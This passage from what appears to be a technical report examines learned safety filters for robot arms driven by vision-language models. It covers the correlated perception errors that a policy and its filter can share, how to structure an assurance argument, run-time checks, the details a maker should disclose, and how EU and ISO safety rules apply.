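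Learned policies and learned filters often have a common origin. In the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) report that most vision-language-action models inherit image encoders trained on large collections of captioned pictures, such as CLIP or SigLIP. Developers usually leave these encoders frozen or change them only slightly. A filter with the same encoder as the policy may miss the same objects, which would fit the correlated errors Bugaud found across model families.

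The language-conditioned filter is closer still, because its critic takes the internal features of π0.5 as input. If these features do not distinguish a wine bottle from a milk box, a π0.5 policy and its filter would both confuse them. The experiments did not test this risk, because separate controllers built for each task, rather than π0.5, proposed the movements.

Park and colleagues' filter, KNOWS, relies on the policy, π0.5, to identify the object that the arm is about to handle. A separate segmentation network outlines all the movable objects, the software fits an ellipsoid around each one, and the filter treats all of them except that object as obstacles. The software identifies the object from one of π0.5's attention heads, a component that gives some parts of the image more weight than others. Park and colleagues chose this head after four episodes from one group of tasks.

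Suppose π0.5 is told to pick up a cup but misreads the scene and reaches for the wine glass beside it. The model's attention moves to the glass, so the software removes the glass from the obstacles and adds the cup. The filter then lets the arm grab the glass. If two objects receive similar attention, the software exempts neither, which helps when the model is undecided but not when it confidently picks the wrong object.

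Park and colleagues recorded the head's attention in 80 episodes of long tasks, 44 successful and 36 failed. In random pairs of one success and one failure, the successful episode had more early attention on the correct object 89% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They see this as an opportunity because a better policy would also produce a better filter. But the result also means the exemption is probably least reliable when the policy is going wrong.

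On long tasks with still obstacles, KNOWS collided in 45.5% and 39.5% of episodes at two difficulty levels. A comparison filter that received the obstacle from the simulator collided in 32% and 14%. Errors in the fitted shapes may explain part of this gap. With moving obstacles, KNOWS did far better than the comparison filter, which never updated its obstacle and collided in 71% of episodes on average. KNOWS can update at every step because reading the attention takes under a millisecond.

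A tester could measure the common cause by collecting the episodes in which the unfiltered policy hits a hazard and checking how often the filter's safe set fails to account for that hazard. If the safe set misses hazards more often in these episodes than in others, the average error rate understates m. An engineer could also get the exemption from a separate model that reads the instruction, which removes the most direct link between the policy and the filter.

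### Plainer protections

Some simpler measures, such as a fixed geometric limit, need no learned recognition. The limit is also a barrier function, but a person chooses h in advance. For example, an installer can forbid the arm from carrying anything over the half of the table where the laptop belongs and check the boundary with a tape measure. Anyone can then verify the theorem's containment premise, which holds as long as the laptop stays in that half.

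Lower speed and force reduce the harm from a collision even if the robot failed to detect what it hit. Halving an arm's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. This helps a person the camera missed, but it does little for a laptop when the robot spills a cup over it. Light curtains and laser scanners have failure rates that engineers can calculate, but they cannot identify objects.

| Harm | Protection without learned recognition | What a learned safe set can add |
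|---|---|---|
| The arm hits a person | Speed and force limits, a light curtain or scanner | Fewer unnecessary stops |
| The arm knocks over a glass | A barrier around everything on a depth map | Permission to touch the right object |
| Water spills on a laptop | A lid on the cup, a fixed zone for electronics | Protection that follows the laptop |
| The robot drives across a wet floor | A physical barrier around the wet area | A response to a warning sign alone |

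For the first two harms, the learned model mainly makes the robot more useful, so an engineer can rely on the plain measures for assurance. The model matters more for safety in the last two, where the danger depends on what the objects are. Even there, a lid on the cup costs almost nothing and still works when the VLM is wrong.

### When the filter adds much, little or nothing

The filter adds the most assurance when the policy often proposes dangerous movements, the hazards are few and known, and someone has measured how often the safe set wrongly includes those hazards in the rooms where the robot will work. The filter should get its obstacle data from a source that does not share the policy's mistakes, and the robot should be able to stop safely. The results of Wilkinson and colleagues indicate that a depth-based barrier around a clumsy learned policy comes close to meeting these conditions.

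A formal filter adds little when fixed limits or slow movement already prevent the same harm. It also adds little assurance when nobody has measured m, because the robot may well be safer but its owner has no basis for saying by how much.

A formal filter adds no assurance against a hazard missing from the safe set, or against harm that h does not describe, such as a gripper opening too early. It also adds none when the policy and the filter misread an object in the same way.

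A formal filter can increase total harm if people respond to the proof by taking more risks. AEGIS cut the collision rate per episode by a factor of about 3.7. An owner who trusted the guarantee enough to run the robot four times as often in the same scenes would have more collisions than before.

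## How should an assurance argument say what the proof covers?

An owner who knows only that a robot's filter has a proof cannot tell what the proof leaves out. Engineers usually describe those limits in an assurance argument, a structured, evidence-based case that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They call it a safety case when it covers only safety.

A claim is a statement that may be true or false, such as "the arm keeps the cup 10 cm from the laptop". Evidence supports the claim and can be a proof, a test result or a measurement. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Context specifies what the claim is about, such as which kitchen the arm is in. An assumption is something the argument relies on without evidence. A defeater is a reason to doubt the claim (somebody saw the cup pass over the laptop), the evidence (the model had seen the test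 images in training) or the reasoning (the tests were sound, but they took place in another kitchen).

Goal structuring notation (GSN) presents an assurance argument as a tree diagram. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) lists its six elements. Goals are the claims, strategies explain how a goal divides into smaller ones, and solutions are the evidence at the ends of the branches. Contexts, assumptions and justifications are attached to the goals and strategies they apply to. In the paper's example, the top goal is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. A strategy further down addresses each identified hazard separately, and one resulting goal is that a particular hazard no longer exists.

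In that example the list of hazards is context, because engineers drew it up in an earlier analysis. If a robot's VLM draws up the list in each new scene, the completeness of the list has to be a goal with its own evidence instead.

### An argument for the cup and the laptop

Suppose an arm carries water in one particular kitchen, and the owner accepts the 1% risk per task from the earlier budget. The top claim could read:

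> When the arm carries an open cup of water across the table in this kitchen, with one laptop on the table, the cup comes within 10 cm of the laptop in at most 1% of tasks.

This claim specifies the task, the place and the tolerated risk, so a reader can tell when it does not apply. But it is about distance, and the owner wants a dry laptop. A cup 12 cm away could tip over and wet the laptop without making the claim false. Covering that case would require further claims about grip, tilt and splashing, and adding a lid may be easier than gathering evidence for all of them.

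The strategy is the four-premise theorem, and the invariance proof supports only this sub-claim:

> The cup stays in the given safe set if it starts there, no update to the set leaves it outside, some command always satisfies the constraints, and the arm moves as the equations predict.

The real laptop does not appear in this sub-claim. The proof is also about equations, so a code review and tests against worked examples have to show that the program solves the same problem. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues), the report of a 2024 seminar, describes such proofs as context-dependent, not absolute, and treats how to describe that context systematically as an open problem.

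Each premise then becomes a claim with its own evidence and a named person or team responsible for it. Containment needs two claims, one about missing rules and one about misplaced boundaries.

| Claim | Evidence before use | Owner of the claim | Run-time check | Response when the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment, rule: the list omits the laptop in at most 0.4% of tasks | 748 new scenes without a miss | The team that chose the VLM | A depth camera looks for objects on the table that have no label | Stop, forbid the space around the object, ask a person |
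| Containment, boundary: the forbidden region fails to cover the real one in at most 0.4% of tasks | 748 scenes with measured positions | The perception engineers | Two cameras locate the laptop's edge separately | Stop if they differ by more than the extra margin |
| Update: a new set excludes the cup's position in at most 0.1% of tasks | 2,995 runs in which a laptop appears or moves without warning | The integrator who combined the parts | The age of the latest image, and the sign of h at each update | Stop if the image is too old; back away if h is negative |
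| Feasibility: some command always satisfies the constraint | A proof that a zero command is allowed while h ≥ 0 | The filter's developer | Solver status and any slack | Stop; never send the unfiltered command |
| Model: the arm moves as predicted; with feasibility, fails in at most 0.1% of tasks | 2,995 runs with a correct safe set | The control engineer | Predicted against measured position at every step | Slow down; stop if the difference persists |

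If all the tests succeed, the 1% holds with 80% confidence, as calculated earlier, and the argument should give that figure beside the claim.

The responses need support too. Stopping is a poor response if the arm might stop above the laptop, so the argument needs a claim about where the arm can stop. A reader also can't assume that a filter will stop the robot, since Agarwal's does not when the solver fails.

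The argument should also include defeaters, which are objections that could undermine its claims. For example, someone might object to the first row because the testers photographed all 748 scenes on one bright morning. The team can answer with new photographs taken at different times of day. If it has no answer, the objection should stay in the diagram, marked as open, so the owner can decide whether to run the robot after dark.

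Somebody has to make sure that the conditions "in this kitchen" and "one laptop" stay true. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that older definitions limit a safety case to a given environment and often rely on a human operator to stay inside it, as a pilot avoids extreme weather. A machine without an operator has to enforce the limit itself. The cup robot therefore needs a sixth claim, that it will not start in any other room or with a second laptop on the table. It could check both conditions by comparing the camera view with a stored map and counting laptops. It also needs an acceptable response if someone puts down a second laptop during a task.

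### Run-time checks as evidence

Besides triggering a response, a run-time check records how often a premise fails in real use. Suppose the claim is that h turns negative at an update in at most 0.1% of tasks. At 100 tasks a day, or about 3,000 a month, that allows an average of about three such events a month. If the claim were true, ten or more would occur in only about one month in a thousand, so after such a month the integrator should reopen the claim without waiting for an accident. A month with few or no events is weaker evidence for the claim than the number of tasks suggests, because if the laptop sits in the same place every day, 3,000 tasks may cover only a few different situations.

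Engineers cannot detect a containment failure from the filter's own log. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, make the same point about traditional safety monitors, which check a system's decisions but often assume its perception is correct. Their example is a mobile platform that must not hit anyone. Engineers can check this by comparing the braking distance with a laser reading, but no comparison this simple exists when the monitor has to identify an object.

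Many researchers instead train a second program, a monitor, to flag images that differ from the training data. Ferreira and colleagues warn that familiar images can be dangerous and unfamiliar ones safe, so they recommend judging a monitor by how many wrong answers it catches. For example, suppose the VLM overlooks the laptop in four of 1,000 scenes, and only one of the four is unusual. A monitor that flags every unusual scene and no others would catch only one of the four misses.

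The right response also depends on the cause. If dim light or a dirty lens spoils the image, a backup sensor can help. If the object belongs to none of the model's categories, Ferreira and colleagues advise against any response that depends on a better answer from the same model. For the cup robot, this rules out querying the VLM until it recognises the object.

A person can audit containment directly by checking whether the system listed every laptop in randomly chosen images from past tasks. At 20 images a week, it would take 37 weeks to review as many scenes as the original test contained, but these images come from the robot's actual use, which the original test could only approximate.

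### Wording the claim

Even careful papers state the guarantee in one place and its condition in another. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) states that filters based on control barrier functions "formally guarantee safety of control systems", and later notes that most vision-based filters assume a working perception model. *Intervention-Robust VLA* calls safety filters a common way "to ensure safety during deployment", although the filter's function h can measure the distance to the perceived obstacle. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) says more directly that classical filters "implicitly assume full perception of the environment".

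An assurance argument should report measured results with the same care. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* says its filter makes the robot satisfy spoken constraints "to a meaningful extent". This is a fair summary, but the 26% collision rate with named objects is much more useful to an owner.

| Wording to avoid | What it hides | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "The robot is provably safe." | The proof concerns the given safe set | "The cup stays in the given safe set if it starts there, no update excludes it, a permitted command exists and the arm moves as modelled. Tests, not the proof, support the claim that the set is correct." |
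| "Zero safety violations" | The system wrote the constraints | "The arm broke none of the system's own constraints in 40 runs. Nobody has checked those constraints against an independent list." |
| "Detects hazards with 99% accuracy" | Missed dangers and false alarms count alike, and the test set is unknown | "The model missed no laptop in 748 scenes from this kitchen, so it misses fewer than 0.4% with 95% confidence if future scenes resemble these." |
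| "Fails safe" | What the arm does | "If the solver finds no command, the arm stops and keeps hold of the cup, even above a laptop." |

Koopman and Widen recommend never using "safe" on its own and prefer "acceptably safe" or "has acceptable safety", because they lead readers to ask who accepted the risk. Salespeople will want to shorten these wordings. To stay true, a short version should keep the condition, as "stays out of the zones it has been given" does.

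### What the maker should disclose

A reader who was not involved in the tests needs enough detail to judge them.

- Model version: the exact version of the VLM, the prompt, any compression, and the versions of the detector and mapping software. The prompt belongs here because changing it alone made Brunke and colleagues' model miss far fewer constraints.
- Test set: how many scenes, from which rooms and dates, who chose them, and whether anyone adjusted the prompt after seeing the results.
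- Ground truth: who wrote the reference list of dangers, whether they had seen the model's answers, how often they disagreed, and how the testers measured positions.
- Error rates: missed dangers and false alarms separately, as counts with confidence limits, and per task as well as per image. The longest run of consecutive misses belongs here too.
- Latency: the time from taking the image to using the new safe set, including the slowest cases as well as the average.
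- Behaviour when no command satisfies the constraints: what the arm does, how often this happened in tests, and how much slack the filter allows.
- Conditions not tested: for instance night-time lighting, objects outside the detector's categories, a laptop standing on its side, or a picture of a laptop on a magazine cover.

Czarnecki and Salay identify seven sources of uncertainty in learned perception, which can help check such a list for gaps. Besides the factors mentioned earlier, they include the concept itself (people may disagree about what it covers), how much each scene reveals, and the trained model. Delay is not among them, although Czarnecki and Salay include timing in their requirements for perception. They left the structure of a safety argument about perception to later work.

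A maker should also disclose whether the model's developer permits the use, since some terms, such as Google DeepMind's, exclude safety-critical applications.

### What a new model version reopens

Replacing the VLM does not affect the invariance proof, because the proof holds for any given safe set. The evidence for the model premise also still applies, because the motors and the equations of motion are the same. The rest of the argument needs to be reviewed.

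The rule test has to be repeated for a new version of the VLM, even if that version scores better on average. Two versions that each miss three scenes in 748 may miss different ones, and the new misses may be more dangerous. If the VLM also supplies the names that the detector searches for, a change from "laptop" to "notebook" can alter the boundary, so the boundary test has to be repeated too. A slower model invalidates the update claim, and one that lists more hazards may leave the filter without a permitted command. A new prompt or a more compressed copy of the same model can have the same effects, so the same checks apply.

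The rule test is easy to repeat on recorded scenes because the arm does not have to move, so a team may test many versions of the model. A model that misses 0.4% of laptops has a 5% chance of passing 748 scenes without a miss. If a team tries five such versions and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%. The team should therefore keep some scenes unused until it has chosen a version, and report how many versions it tried.

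A supplier that hosts the VLM on its own servers may replace it without telling the robot's maker. The robot's software should therefore check the model's version at start-up, and should not run if that version is not listed in the assurance argument.

Troubitsyna and colleagues also conclude that safety cases for autonomous systems in general need updates as the system changes and as evidence arrives from operation, but they found no agreement on how to do this. Some researchers treat the argument as a model that software can evaluate automatically, while others treat it as a document for people and keep the calculations separate. For the cup robot, a simple version of the first approach would be enough, such as a program that marks claims as open whenever a version number changes.

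### Hazards without a fault

Koopman and Widen compare how three car standards define safety. One of them, ISO 26262, defines it as the absence of unreasonable risk and traces hazards to malfunctions. Koopman and Widen observe that this approach implicitly treats a system that perfectly implements its design as safe. But a VLM that supplies a robot's safe set could run exactly as designed and still fail to flag water above a laptop as unsafe. Because this is not a malfunction, an argument built only on ISO 26262 could miss the main risk.

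ISO 21448 was written for that gap. It covers "functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in the specification or limits on performance, which cause harm when a triggering condition occurs. For the cup robot, a missing rule resembles a gap in the specification, and a laptop placed 8 cm too far away is a performance limit. A shiny table that confuses the depth camera would be a triggering condition.

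UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, calls for a safety case for the whole system and recommends adding up the system's risks. It counts property damage as a loss, so it would include water damage to a laptop. ISO 26262 counts only harm to people. A robot maker can borrow these ideas, but neither standard covers a kitchen robot arm.

Koopman and Widen argue that even these definitions fall short, citing incidents on American roads. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work, often by stopping where they were. No report definitely linked any of these cases to an injury, but a stopped car can delay an ambulance. In a separate incident, a robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, but that did not make the situation safe. The robotaxi lost track of the pedestrian and then pulled over to the side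 of the road, dragging the person underneath.

A second objection is that ISO 21448 relies on developers finding and fixing enough dangerous scenarios before release, which fails if the risk is spread over very many hazards that are each very rare. Suppose 1,000 kinds of hazard each occur once in 100,000 tasks, for a total risk of about 1% per task. A test of 748 scenes would reveal seven or eight of them, and fixing those would lower the total only to about 0.99%. UL 4600 handles this better because it requires developers to track safety indicators after release and correct problems as they appear.

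Koopman and Widen also reject the idea that a lower total risk is enough. A car that rolled through stop signs might in theory cause fewer rear-end collisions, but the public would still be right to object. They propose defining acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints that everyone affected has a say in, usually including a limit on total risk. In the kitchen, a flatmate could insist that the robot never carries water over their desk, whatever the average risk. The proposal makes a safety case harder to complete, because somebody has to identify everyone affected. Koopman and Widen present it as the start of a discussion.

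The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, the revision spells out requirements that earlier editions only implied. Neither of the standard's two parts covers home robots. Part 1 excludes household consumer products and service robots, according to ANSI, which sells the standard in the United States. Part 2 excludes places to which the public or non-working adults have access (ISO, 2025). IBF Solutions, a company that sells machine-safety software, reports that the European Union listed both parts under its old Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer that follows them is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover.

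### Machine learning under the EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the old directive and applies from 20 January 2027. A maker must first remove hazards or minimise risks by design, then add protective measures, and finally inform users of the risks that remain. The maker must therefore consider a lid for the cup before relying on the filter, and must tell users the filter's limits. The Regulation does not cover every robot in this report, since it excludes machines made for temporary laboratory research and some household appliances that other EU rules cover.

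The technical requirements of the EU Machinery Regulation define a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, so a knife near a hand would count but a wet laptop would not. The Regulation requires an independent assessment of safety functions "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", as the European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products*, confirms. If the learned system is built into a larger machine, the assessors examine only the learned system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). A certificate for the VLM would therefore not show that the arm can stop in time when the VLM's answer arrives.

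The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Most learned models, including the VLMs in this report, stop learning before installation. The testing company Intertek (2025) favours a reading based on what the system can do, not only on when it learned. On a narrower reading, a frozen VLM could fall outside compulsory assessment. Official guidance may settle this, but IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported in November 2026 that the drafters had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions.

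Several requirements bear directly on a filter with a learned safe set:

- The maker must fix the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment. The machine may not change its settings or rules in ways that could be hazardous. A VLM that rewrites the rules in every scene is hard to reconcile with this. A safer design would let the VLM add constraints to a fixed list but never remove any, though an added constraint can still leave the arm without a permitted command.
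- A self-evolving system may not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, which calls for a fixed outer limit that the VLM cannot change.
- A piece that the machine holds must not fall. The barrier function for the cup's position does not cover this.
- The machine must identify the installed software that it needs to operate safely. The text leaves a VLM on a remote server in doubt.
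- The maker must enable a log of safety software versions that covers five years after each upload. For self-evolving systems, data on safety decisions must be kept for one year.

The Regulation's definition of "substantial modification" covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. A planned VLM update falls outside it, even if the new version misses more hazards. Manufacturers must still keep their products in conformity when the design changes, so the assurance argument needs its own, stricter rule for when to reopen claims.

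The EU's AI requirements for machinery are still changing. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law adopted on 8 July 2026, took effect on 27 July, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Machinery no longer falls directly under the AI Act's detailed rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI systems, a maker can rely on standards written for the AI Act.

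Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers in limbo. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague, so that the emergency brake never engages, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The Omnibus sets the same date for AI in other regulated products, so the delay is not special to machinery. Their point about records is stronger. The Regulation requires some systems to store data on safety decisions, but only so that a national authority can check conformity on request, and that clause gives the forklift driver no right to see the data.
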